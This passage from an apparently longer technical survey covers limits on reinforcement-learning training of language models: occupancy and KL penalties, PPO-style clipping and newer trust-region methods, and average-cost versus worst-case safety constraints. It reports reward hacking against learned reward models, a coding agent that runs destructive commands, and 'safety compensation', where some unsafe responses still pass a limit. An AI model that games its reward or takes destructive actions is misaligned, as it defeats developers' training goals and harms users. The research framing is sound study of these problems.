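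For a chatbot, limits on actions and limits on occupancy are equivalent. If the whole response is one action, the only state is the prompt, which the policy doesn't control. If each token is an action, the state is the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in this case the KL divergence between occupancy measures equals the total action KL. Their language-model experiment therefore compares chi-squared with KL but doesn't test whether limiting occupancy works better than limiting actions.

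The experiment trained a fine-tuned language model with 1.4 billion parameters on scores from a 70-million-parameter reward model. It used an 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of the true reward.

| | Base policy | No penalty | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median score from the larger reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Median win rate against the base policy | – | – | 51.5% | 52.8% |
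| Range of win rates over five runs | – | – | 11.9–53.8% | 52.0–54.0% |

The medians hardly differ, but one of the five KL runs collapsed and none of the chi-squared runs did. Chi-squared was also easier to tune. It beat the base policy at strengths from 0.0008 to 0.08, while KL beat it only at 0.025 and 0.08.

The experiment shows that this chi-squared penalty is steadier than a common but faulty KL penalty, but not that chi-squared beats KL with the right gradient. The KL penalty was K3 in the loss, which does little to restrain new behavior. The chi-squared term was also in the loss, where its gradient is that of KL(π₀ ‖ π) plus half that of the true chi-squared divergence. On a response whose probability has risen from one in a million to 10%, the chi-squared term's pull is about 100,000, compared with 1 for K3 in the loss and 11.5 for a correct KL penalty.

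Laidlaw and colleagues expected differences in actions to stop matching differences in occupancy once developers trained language models over several turns of conversation or with tools. A coding agent that has a 0.1% chance of running a destructive command at each step will run at least one in 39% of 500-step tasks. Different commands can also leave a computer in the same condition, so a penalty on total action KL would restrict many changes that don't affect the result.

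### What an occupancy limit needs

An occupancy limit is only as good as the base policy it uses as a reference. In the traffic, insulin and pandemic environments, the base policy was a network trained to imitate a controller or a set of hand-written and real government strategies. The limit therefore inherits any differences between the network and what it imitates, so a situation that only the network gets into will count as normal under the limit.

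A good base policy also limits improvement. The chi-squared divergence is infinite if the new policy does anything the base policy never does, so the guarantee rules out any gain that depends on reaching a new situation. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that even when a better policy stays within situations the base policy reaches, the theorem's lower bound may never rise above zero. A developer could then avoid reward hacking but have no guarantee of improving on the base policy.

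Estimating occupancy means running the new policy and observing which states it visits, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with real patients. Rare disasters are also the hardest to detect. Each batch in the insulin experiments held 100,000 steps, so a state the policy visits once in a million steps would be missing from about nine batches in ten, and the discriminator cannot correct for states absent from its data.

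When an extreme state does appear, ORPO may penalize it too little. Laidlaw and colleagues had to cap the discriminator's contribution to the reward because numerical errors otherwise stopped the training. They also dropped the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating the chi-squared divergence. Making the cap ten times larger or smaller had little effect on the results in the four environments. But with any cap, a large enough proxy reward can outweigh the penalty, which weakens the protection against extreme rewards that chi-squared was meant to add.

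A follow-up paper, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, objects that ORPO trains against one fixed proxy, although many rewards could have the same correlation with the true one. Its method trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward that the correlation allows. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and waiting time, the method can rule out implausible rewards, and a developer can see which weights would do the most damage.

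## Clipping each token when the whole response matters

A KL penalty limits how far a policy can end up from a fixed reference model. Reinforcement learning usually also limits how far the policy can move from the version that generated the current batch of responses. This second limit is meant to keep the training signal reliable.

Generating responses is slow, so developers use each batch for several updates. After the first update, the responses come from an old policy. To correct for this, the training code weights each response by its importance ratio, which is the new policy's probability of producing it divided by the old policy's. Suppose the old policy solves a problem by algebra 99 times in 100 and guesses once. If the new policy guesses half the time, the one guess gets a weight of 50 and the 99 algebraic solutions get about 0.5 each. Half of the estimated reward then depends on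 a single response, which may have been right by luck. If the new policy guesses 1.2% of the time, the weight is only 1.2 and luck matters much less. Old data therefore give reliable estimates only for policies close to the old one, which researchers call the trust region.

### From a distance to a ratio

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) developed this idea into a method called TRPO. In its theoretical form, TRPO maximizes the reward estimated from old data, minus a penalty on the KL divergence between the old and new policies. The penalty uses the largest divergence in any state. For a language model, a state is a prompt plus the text so far. The paper proves that such an update never lowers the true average reward.

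Nobody can check every state, so the practical version of TRPO caps the average KL divergence rather than the maximum, as the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same substitution for language models, using an average over the batch. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that no cap on the average can bound the maximum, since a large divergence in a rare enough context hardly changes the average. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves, however, that a cap on the average limits how much performance one update can lose.

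TRPO also needs information about the curvature of the objective, which is expensive to compute for a large network. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO as a simpler method. For each sampled token, PPO maximizes

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ).

Here r is the token's importance ratio, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. The clip width ε is often 0.2. The advantage A measures how much better the result was than expected. GRPO keeps the formula but calculates the advantage by comparing several responses to the same prompt. If 4 of 16 responses are correct and each correct response gets a reward of 1, every token in a correct response has an advantage of 0.75 and every token in a wrong response has −0.25.

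### When the clip has no effect

With a clip width of 0.2, a token can't raise the objective any further once its ratio passes 1.2 if its advantage is positive, or falls below 0.8 if its advantage is negative. Its gradient then becomes zero.

The clip has no effect while a token's ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2. The old and new policies are the same at the first update on a fresh batch, so every ratio should be 1, and a developer who uses each batch only once would never trigger the clip.

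The clip also has no effect when an update would bring the ratio back toward 1. If A is −1 and r is 3, the formula takes the smaller of −3 and −1.2, which is −3, and the token keeps its full gradient. This lets training reverse a change that went too far.

Even when the clip takes effect, it only zeroes the token's contribution to the gradient and doesn't pull the ratio back into range. Updates for other tokens change the same weights and can push the ratio further out. A single large update can also overshoot the range, because the code calculates the ratios before the update.

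### A token's ratio and the change in the distribution

The total variation between the old and new policies' next-token distributions is half the average of |r − 1| over the tokens that the old policy might produce. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that PPO checks |r − 1| only for the token that the old policy produced. This estimates the average from a single sample, and the estimate depends heavily on how likely that token was.

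In their first example, a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. Its ratio is 100, so the clip blocks any further increase, although less than 1% of the total probability has moved. In their second example, a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The clip allows this change because the ratio is 0.808, just inside a clip width of 0.2, although 19% of the total probability has moved to other tokens, about 19 times as much as in the first example.

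The restriction on rare tokens slows learning. If each batch could raise a token's probability by at most 20%, going from 0.0001 to 0.01 would take 26 batches. Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems and found that removing the clip for tokens with a probability below 0.1 made training substantially faster. Removing both the upper and lower limits worked best. Removing only the upper limit helped little, and removing only the lower one sped up early learning but later made the policy's outputs too uniform, after which its reward fell.

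Qi and colleagues also listed the tokens that the clip blocked most often in a 4-billion-parameter model. They take the presence of numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since" as evidence that the clip interferes with reasoning. But the lists also include "the" and the comma. A token could be blocked often just because it is common, so the lists alone don't show that the clip is more likely to block tokens that matter for reasoning.

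### Small changes that multiply

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token in a 1,000-token response becomes 1.01 times as likely, every token's ratio is well inside PPO's clip range, but the whole response becomes 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000 times as likely. PPO's objective adds the tokens' changes, for a total of 1,000 × 0.01 = 10.

The ratio for a whole response averages 1 over responses from the old policy, so at most one in 21,000 of them can have a ratio this high. Most responses contain token ratios both above and below 1, which partly cancel when multiplied. But the clip applies to each token separately and sets no useful limit on the product.

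PPO's objective adds up the effects of changes to individual tokens. It evaluates each change in contexts generated by the old policy, but the new policy will generate different ones. The standard theory bounds the resulting error. Let T be the number of tokens in a response, let the reward lie between 0 and 1, and let d be the largest total variation between the two policies' next-token distributions in any context. Deriving the bound takes four steps.

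1. Each earlier token adds at most d to the difference between the texts the two policies write. Before token t, the total variation between their contexts is therefore at most (t − 1) × d.
2. In any one context, choosing the next token with the new policy instead of the old one changes the expected reward by at most 2d.
3. Averaging this change over the wrong contexts gives an error of at most 2 × 2d × (t − 1)d = 4(t − 1)d².
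4. Adding the errors for all T tokens gives 2T(T − 1)d². By Pinsker's inequality, d² is at most half the largest KL divergence per token, δ, so the total error is at most T(T − 1)δ.

Li and colleagues calculate the result for a response of 4,096 tokens and a maximum KL divergence of 0.0001 nats per token:

4,096 × 4,095 × 0.0001 ≈ 1,677.

The average reward can't change by more than 1, so an error bound of 1,677 rules out nothing. The second step could use d instead of 2d, but that would only halve the bound. To reduce the bound to 0.01, a developer would have to cap the KL divergence at about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per token.

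The number is a poor guide to the size of the error in practice, because by the last token the first step allows a total variation of 29 between the contexts, and total variation can't exceed 1. The bound shows only that a small change per token doesn't guarantee a reliable training signal for a long response. The signal may still be reliable, and developers have trained many good models with PPO and GRPO.

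### Identical weights, different probabilities

Developers usually generate responses with one program, built for speed, and update the weights with another. The two programs can give the same token different probabilities even with identical weights. Computers round after each addition, so the order of addition can slightly change the sum. The two programs order their calculations differently, and some generation software also stores intermediate results at lower precision.

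The differences are larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks the model selects, and the probability of a token can then jump. If the generation software gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the training software gives it 0.9, the ratio is 900 before training has changed anything. If the response also scored badly, the clip has no effect and the token's update is 900 times its normal strength. (Li and colleagues describe the jump in the other direction, from 0.9 to 0.001, but by their own definition that ratio would be about 0.001.)

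Many open-source libraries deal with the mismatch between the sampling and training software by recalculating the old policy's probabilities with the training software and using those in the ratio. Every ratio then starts at 1, but the clip limits only the change since the last batch, as computed by the training software. The mismatch can grow without affecting the clip.

Qi and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 1,460 competition mathematics problems the model could already solve, so stable training should have reached almost 100% accuracy. Methods with no trust region collapsed as the gap between the two programs grew, even at a very low learning rate. A PPO-style method that clipped the recalculated ratio collapsed too. Their own method, DPPO, reached nearly perfect accuracy when it measured change from the generation software's probabilities, but collapsed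 when they switched it to the recalculated ones. Using the generation software's probabilities also avoids the recalculation, which they estimate cuts training compute by about 25%.

In a further test, Qi and colleagues started from an unstable method with no limit and added one rule, which blocked an update only if the response had scored badly and the sampled token's probability had fallen by at least 0.5. At most 0.5% of updates met this condition, but blocking them was enough to stabilize training. They suggest that strongly penalizing a token that the model considers likely may damage what it has learned.

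This is good evidence for having a limit and for measuring it from the right probabilities, but weaker evidence against using ratios. A token whose probability falls by 0.5 has a ratio of at most 0.5, so an ordinary clip at 0.8 would also have blocked all these updates if it had used the generation software's probabilities.

### Limiting the distribution at each token

Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) keeps PPO's rule that an update toward the old policy is always allowed, but replaces the test on the ratio with a test on how much the distribution has changed. Storing the full distribution for every token would take too much memory, so the simplest version treats the sampled token as one outcome and all other tokens as a second. It then calculates either the total variation or KL(old ‖ new) between these two-outcome distributions.

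The table applies the thresholds from most of Qi and colleagues' large experiments to their two examples, assuming that training keeps pushing the probability in the same direction.

| Change in the token's probability | Clip, width 0.2 | DPPO, total variation 0.2 | DPPO, KL 0.05 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | Blocks (ratio 100) | Allows (0.0099) | Allows (0.009) |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | Allows (ratio 0.808) | Allows (0.19) | Blocks (0.18) |

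The total variation version allows both changes, so it doesn't fix the second example. A threshold of 0.2 never blocks a fall in probability that a clip of width 0.2 would allow, because reducing a probability by less than 20% can't lower it by more than 0.2. Most of this version's advantage over clipping must come from letting the probabilities of rare tokens change more freely. The KL version handles both examples as intended.

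Qi and colleagues compared DPPO with GRPO in five setups, with models of 8 billion and 30 billion parameters scored on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). DPPO learned faster and finished with better results in all five, and GRPO collapsed in one. On the 30-billion-parameter base model, DPPO also beat versions of the other methods that used router replay, which makes the training software select the same subnetworks as the generation software.

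The two-outcome calculation can miss large changes. If the sampled token stays at 0.3 while two others swap probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, the true total variation is 0.5 but the calculated value is 0. Qi and colleagues prove that their approximations never exceed the true divergence, so capping an approximation does not cap the divergence itself. A version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens can miss much less, since those tokens held 99.4% of the probability at the start of one training run and 99.9% after 100 steps. This version performed about as well as the two-outcome one, which suggests that the missed changes did little harm in these experiments.

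When a token's new distribution is too far from the old one in KL divergence, *TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with the closest distribution inside the limit, which is a blend of the two. TROLL calculates the gradient through the replacement, so the token still contributes to learning, whereas clipping discards the gradient for a token outside its range. To save memory, TROLL keeps only the most likely tokens in each distribution. Out of a vocabulary of about 152,000, five to ten tokens usually cover 99.999% of the probability.

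The table shows the share of held-out mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B solved after training with each method.

| Training method | With clipping | With TROLL |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.0% | 69.1% |
| Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO | 65.3% | 67.4% |
| PPO | 60.2% | 71.5% |
| REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 72.8% |

On programming problems, TROLL raised success rates by 7 to 18 percentage points across several sizes of Qwen3. It changed about as many tokens as clipping did, so a stricter limit doesn't explain the improvement. The extra computation was modest and proportionally smaller for larger models. Becker and colleagues tested only dense models, which have no expert subnetworks, and none with more than 14 billion parameters. They have not shown that TROLL works despite the sudden jumps in mixture-of-experts models.

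TROLL also has a mismatch, because its limit holds exactly for the replacement distributions, but the model that generates the next batch uses its original, unrestricted outputs. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that these outputs could be arbitrarily far from the old policy, so they add a soft limit on the model itself, a penalty that pulls it toward the replacements.

Both methods improve the measurement at each token. Neither limits what happens when many permitted changes add up over a response.

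### Judging the whole response

Li and colleagues propose Trust Region Masking, which discards a whole response if the KL divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. They argue that removing only that token isn't enough, because the rest of the response still comes from a context where the two policies disagree. A second version discards a response if its average KL divergence per token is too high. The training code already has both programs' outputs, so it can calculate the exact divergence if it stores them. Otherwise, it can use the K2 and K3 estimates.

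They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using different software for generation and training, and tested it on AIME 2025. With PPO's clip, the gap between the two programs was larger and the scores were worse than with unclipped importance ratios. Both versions of masking kept the gap small and the scores rising, with thresholds of 0.05 nats for the maximum and 0.001 for the average. When they doubled the thresholds, each version failed on its own, but the two together still worked.

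The paper also derives tighter error bounds. For the example with 4,096 tokens and 0.0001 nats per token, its table includes these values:

| Bound | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| Classical | 1,677 |
| Same method, but no total variation may exceed 1 | 114 |
| Pinsker's inequality applied to the whole text so far | 35 |
| Total KL for the response assumed to be 0.01 nats | 8.2 |
| Total variation also measured directly | 4.1 |

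The last two rows are based on the assumption that the total is 0.01 nats. A cap of 0.0001 nats per token wouldn't ensure this, because it would allow a total of 0.41 nats. The final row is also based on the assumption that the total variation between the policies' whole responses is 0.05.

An error bound of 4.1 is uninformative when the reward lies between 0 and 1, although Li and colleagues call their guarantee the first non-vacuous one for long responses. With this bound, a developer can guarantee an improvement only if old data predict a gain of more than 4.1. By contrast, if the total variation between whole responses is 0.05, the average reward can't change by more than 0.05. The experiments also used a threshold 500 times as high as the one in the table.

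Li and colleagues acknowledge a more basic problem with the guarantee. It requires the KL divergence to be below the threshold in every context that the policy could reach, but masking checks only the contexts in the sampled responses. If any reachable context violates this condition, the guarantee doesn't apply, even if masking discards every violation it finds, and if none does, masking has nothing to discard. A violation that occurs in one response in 10,000 would be absent from about 95% of batches of 512 responses.

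Masking can still remove destructive updates and help developers detect that the two policies have drifted apart. Li and colleagues recommend keeping the share of accepted responses above 70%. This is a practical guide and doesn't test the guarantee, since even one rejected response shows that the condition has failed. They also prove a weaker result that doesn't need the condition, but it subtracts the share of rejected responses from the guaranteed gain. If masking rejects 30% of responses, the predicted gain must exceed 0.3 before the result guarantees any improvement.

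Checking the maximum also penalizes length. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, masking accepts about 90% of 1,000-token responses but only 20% of 16,000-token ones. Difficult problems often need long solutions, so the method may discard the responses most useful for training.

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) looks at whole responses in another way. Qwen, the group that develops the Qwen models, designed it and reports that it is more stable and efficient than GRPO, particularly for large mixture-of-experts models. GSPO gives every token in a response the same ratio and applies the clip to that. As *HISPO* (2026) sets out, the ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios,

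s = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T)^(1/T).

If every token has a ratio of 1.01, s is also 1.01, however long the response is. GSPO therefore evaluates the response as a whole but doesn't limit how much likelier the whole response becomes. At s = 1.001, a 1,000-token response has become 2.7 times as likely, and a 10,000-token one about 22,000 times as likely. Changes can also cancel, so s is exactly 1 if half the tokens double in probability and the other half become half as likely.

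A limit on the full product would have the opposite drawback of blocking almost any useful change to a long response, much as a fixed total KL budget does.

The evidence on GSPO is mixed. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics with GSPO's clip, with and without its importance ratios as weights. The learning curves mostly overlapped, so the benefit appears to come from the clip, and using the ratios to correct for old data may be unnecessary. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, GSPO with clipping diverged on both dense models they tested. Qwen3-8B solved none of the held-out problems, compared with 70.6% when TROLL replaced the clip. Clip width may explain some of this disagreement, since *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) reports that GSPO often needs a narrow range to stay stable,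 which can slow learning. Giving every token the same ratio also makes it harder to tell which tokens contributed to the result.

### Stricter limits on early tokens

Changing a token in a response can affect every token after it, so earlier changes can affect more of the response. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use this in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* to design a limit called CPPO. Their error bound weights the change at token t in proportion to T − t, the number of tokens still to come.

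CPPO adds two rules to DPPO's test. The first makes the threshold depend on the token's position. With the settings for smaller models, it rises from a total variation of 0.15 at the first token to about 0.19 at the last. The second rule sets a budget for the average total variation of the text so far. If the budget is 0.015 and the first 100 tokens have averaged 0.016, the threshold for the next token falls from 0.15 to about 0.05. If the average stays above the budget, the threshold reaches zero and CPPO blocks every update that would move the policy further away.

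Mao and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026. It includes CISPO, which caps the size of importance ratios but never blocks an update.

| Method | 1.7B | 1.7B base | 8B base | 30B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| CISPO | 28.8 | 11.9 | 29.6 | Collapsed |
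| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| Masking by maximum | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| Masking by average | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

CPPO did best on every model. The comparison with DPPO is the most informative because both methods used the same estimate of total variation and the same basic threshold. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, each of the two new rules alone improved on DPPO. Results got worse when Mao and colleagues randomly reassigned the position-dependent thresholds to different tokens, so the order of the thresholds matters, not only their variety.

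The results for masking are less encouraging. Discarding responses by their maximum KL divergence, the version covered by Li and colleagues' guarantee, did worse than ordinary GRPO on two of the four models. It did especially badly on the 30-billion-parameter model, where responses could run to about 16,000 tokens. The penalty on long responses is a plausible cause, although this is also the only mixture-of-experts model in the table. Masking by average KL divergence did much better on that model, though it has no such guarantee.

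For each method, Mao and colleagues report the best score any checkpoint achieved on the test problems, which favors methods whose scores fluctuate. Xiangxin Zhou worked on both DPPO and CPPO, so the table isn't an independent test of either.

CPPO's formal guarantee also explains little of its success. With the settings for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and responses of 8,000 tokens, the error bound is about 360,000. This is an eighth of the bound for a uniform threshold, but both are far above the largest possible reward. The theory was useful because it showed that early tokens should have stricter limits, and the experiments support that conclusion.

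### Unstable training and dangerous behavior

The harm these studies document is unstable or inefficient training. Models learned slowly, stopped improving or collapsed, mostly on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. None of the experiments measured whether a faulty trust region makes a model more dangerous. Developers can easily notice a collapse in accuracy, unlike a rare harmful behavior, and can usually return to an earlier checkpoint.

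A reliable training signal can still lead toward the wrong goal. Qi and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter chat model using scores from a learned reward model. After 150 steps, DPPO reached a reward of 51.3 and GRPO reached 36.7. DPPO's model also did better on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares responses to general instructions. Its length-adjusted win rate was 80.9%, compared with 77.1% for GRPO's model and 59.4% before training.

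By step 450, DPPO's reward had risen to 70.3, but the later checkpoints scored lower on AlpacaEval than the one from step 150. Qi and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking. The trust region limited how far each batch could move the policy from the previous version, but it didn't limit how far the policy moved over the whole run or correct the reward model's errors. DPPO also raised the reward faster than GRPO throughout, so a better trust region may lead a policy to exploit those errors sooner.

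## Average-cost limits and the worst cases

KL penalties, occupancy limits and trust regions restrict how far a policy moves, whether or not the move does harm. Developers can also give each episode a cost, a number that is higher for less safe behavior, and keep the average cost within a budget. This limit is closer to what developers care about, but a policy can have an acceptable average and still produce some very bad episodes.

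### How training enforces an average limit

Constrained reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest average reward among those whose average cost is at most d. Training commonly maximizes

average reward − λ × (average cost − d),

where the multiplier λ sets the price of a unit of cost. After each batch of episodes, the training code adds a small multiple of (average cost − d) to λ, but never lets λ fall below zero. With a budget of 25, a batch that averages 40 raises λ and a batch that averages 10 lowers it.

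Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy that has a cost of zero in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, the same as that of a policy with a cost of 10 in every episode. λ falls by the same amount for both, although the first policy reaches four times the budget in a tenth of its episodes.

While λ is above zero, each episode's cost still lowers its score, and a cost of 100 lowers it ten times as much as a cost of 10. This proportional penalty makes sense for harms that add up, such as repair bills, but less sense if a cost of 10 means a scratched bumper and a cost of 100 means an injured pedestrian. Once λ reaches zero, cost has no effect on training until the average exceeds the budget again.

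Researchers were still designing methods around average cost in 2026. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use reward − λ × cost to choose among a language model's responses without changing its weights. They prove that whether λ should rise or fall depends only on whether the average cost is above or below the budget. The spread of the costs affects how quickly the average responds to λ, but not whether the model meets the budget.

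If costs can't be negative, an average limit bounds the worst cases, though loosely. With an average of 25, at most a quarter of episodes can cost 100 or more, and the worst tenth can average at most 250. A developer who needs the worst tenth to average no more than 25 could cap the overall average at 2.5. This guarantee doesn't hold when costs can be negative, as in the best-known use of the method for language models.

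### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained two models on human judgments, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The cost model learns to give positive scores to responses that annotators labeled unsafe and negative scores to safe ones. Dai and colleagues first aimed for a cost of at most zero for every response. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, they limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable safety margin.

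Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, in three rounds. Human annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. Helpfulness ratings also rose. These gains can't be attributed to the average limit alone, because each round also used new human judgments, and from the second round the researchers added prompts that had gotten past the model's safeguards. They did test the adjustable multiplier separately, against seven fixed penalty weights, and none of these gave as good a combination of helpfulness and safety.

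### How safe responses make room for unsafe ones

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a model whose two responses have costs of −10 and +5. The average cost is −2.5, so the model meets an average-cost limit of zero even though its second response is unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this safety compensation. If every safe response had a cost of −10 and every unsafe one +5, a model could meet the limit with two-thirds of its responses unsafe.

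The average also depends on the mix of prompts. If 90% of the training prompts are harmless and their responses score −10, the responses to the remaining 10% can average as high as +90 before the overall average exceeds a limit of zero. A developer could therefore satisfy the limit by adding harmless prompts, without changing how the model answers dangerous ones.

In one experiment, Peng and colleagues chose prompts on which Alpaca-7B already met the average-cost limit, even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. When they fine-tuned with Safe RLHF, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe at the end.

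Optimization also tends to raise the average cost toward the limit when this earns more reward. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model under an average limit of zero. They preferred a version with an average cost of −0.58 to one with −9.47, because it earned more reward and still met the limit. The preferred version's costs had a standard deviation of 16.70. If those costs were normally distributed, about 49% of its responses would have costs above zero and count as unsafe. Liu, Zheng and Sun acknowledge that their objective puts little emphasis on the spread of costs.

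### Penalizing every unsafe response

Peng and colleagues' alternative, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each negative cost with zero before averaging. Costs of −10 and +5 become 0 and 5, so their average is 2.5 instead of −2.5. A safe response can no longer offset an unsafe one, and the average reaches zero only if every response is safe. RePO's multiplier never falls during training. When a response is safe, the update depends only on its helpfulness.

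The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF on two models. The cost model judged responses to one set of test prompts. GPT-4o judged responses to a different set, mostly prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
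| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

RePO produced more safe responses in every comparison. It also raised the average helpfulness score slightly, while Safe RLHF lowered it. Both Safe RLHF models met the average limit by a wide margin, yet GPT-4o judged about half of their responses unsafe.

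Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of the per-response penalty, but the runs also differed in other ways. Their Alpaca baseline was a model Dai and colleagues had published earlier, and on Llama they gave RePO a learning rate two and a half times as high as the baseline's. RePO also reached a lower average cost on both models, so a stricter average limit might have achieved some of the same improvement. RePO doesn't guarantee that every response is safe, either. Peng and colleagues cap its multiplier, at 15 in the Alpaca runs, so a large enough gain in reward can still outweigh the penalty.

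### The worst tenth of episodes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over a stated worst fraction of episodes. In Tetteh and Fleming's example, the worst 10% of episodes cost 100 each, so the CVaR at 10% is 100, while the overall average is 10. But the CVaR at 50% is only 20, which is within a budget of 25.

Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe if its CVaR at 10%, the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes, is within the budget. They tested five standard algorithms across three simulated navigation tasks, in which a robot must reach goals or press buttons without touching hazards. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, its cost is the number of safety violations, and the budget is 25. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes. The average cost of the worst tenth was between 110 and 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. The table shows the results for the task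 on which they tested all five algorithms.

| Algorithm | Average reward | Average cost | Average cost of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Four of the five policies also broke the average limit, as did every policy on the other two tasks. In those cases the algorithms failed to enforce their limit, which is a different problem from limiting the wrong quantity. CPO, the algorithm from *Constrained Policy Optimization*, is the one example of limiting the wrong quantity. Its average cost of 19 was within the budget, but it was unsafe in the worst tenth of its episodes, which averaged 139. Those episodes contributed 13.9 of the 19, while the other 90% averaged less than 6. CPO also earned very little reward, so its policy was not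 useful.

In a later experiment, on a task where the robot pushes a box, SAC-Lagrangian had an average cost of 8 overall and 76 in the worst tenth of episodes. OQ-SAC, a method that penalizes predicted tail costs, averaged 20 overall and 204 in the worst tenth. When costs can't be negative, the worst tenth can average at most ten times the overall average (OQ-SAC's figures slightly exceed this limit, presumably because of rounding). Both methods were close to the limit, so nearly all their cost came from the worst tenth of episodes.

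### When a stricter limit helps

Measuring the tail of episode costs is not enough to control it. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter limit on navigation tasks, in 38 training runs. The first optimized reward only where the policy seemed able to stay safe. The second gave the policy its remaining budget and penalized it for overspending. The third adjusted the multiplier according to the tail of recent episode costs, and the fourth predicted the tail cost of each possible action.

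All four failed in the same way. As the limits became stricter, reward fell toward zero while the worst-tenth cost stayed above about 130. Tetteh and Fleming evaluated 17 policies in full on the first task, and none was tail-safe.

The results were much better on locomotion tasks, in which simulated robots run and each step above a speed limit adds 1 to the cost. OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on three of the four tasks, and in four of five runs on the fourth. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, it earned a reward of 2,868 with no violations. SAC-Lagrangian earned 3,255, but its worst-tenth cost was 597.

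Limiting only the average cost was sometimes enough to keep the tail safe. A version of OQ-SAC that penalized only the average cost was tail-safe on HalfCheetah and on Hopper, a one-legged robot. On Hopper it also earned more reward than the full method, 1,246 compared with 877. When Tetteh and Fleming lowered SAC-Lagrangian's average-cost budget to 10 or 5, it had no cost even in its worst tenth, though they tested this in single runs on the same two tasks. By contrast, WCSAC, which estimates the tail by assuming that future costs are normally distributed, had a worst-tenth cost of about 180 on Hopper.

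Tetteh and Fleming suggest that tail control works when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. In a separate check of 200 episodes per policy, OQ-SAC stayed within the budget in every HalfCheetah episode and still earned high rewards. On one navigation task, its safe episodes earned almost nothing. On another, some safe episodes earned high rewards, but they made up only 7% of the total. The HalfCheetah robot can run just below its speed limit, whereas hazards in the navigation tasks may lie in the way of the goal.

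This explanation partly restates the result. If the worst ten of 100 episodes average 25 or less, at least 91 episodes must be within the budget, so a useful tail-safe policy must have many safe and rewarding episodes. Counting such episodes describes only the policies that training found, and a better algorithm might still find a safe one.

Tetteh and Fleming present the link as an association, since every success came from locomotion and every failure from navigation. They also varied the number of hazards in one navigation task, training once per setting. With one, four and eight hazards, reward stayed near 27 while the worst-tenth cost rose from 41 to 82 to 177. The run with two hazards was an exception. It stayed within the budget in 94% of episodes, but its worst tenth averaged 116 and it earned no reward. None of the settings was tail-safe, so they did not find a number of hazards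 at which control becomes possible.

### Comparing whole cost distributions

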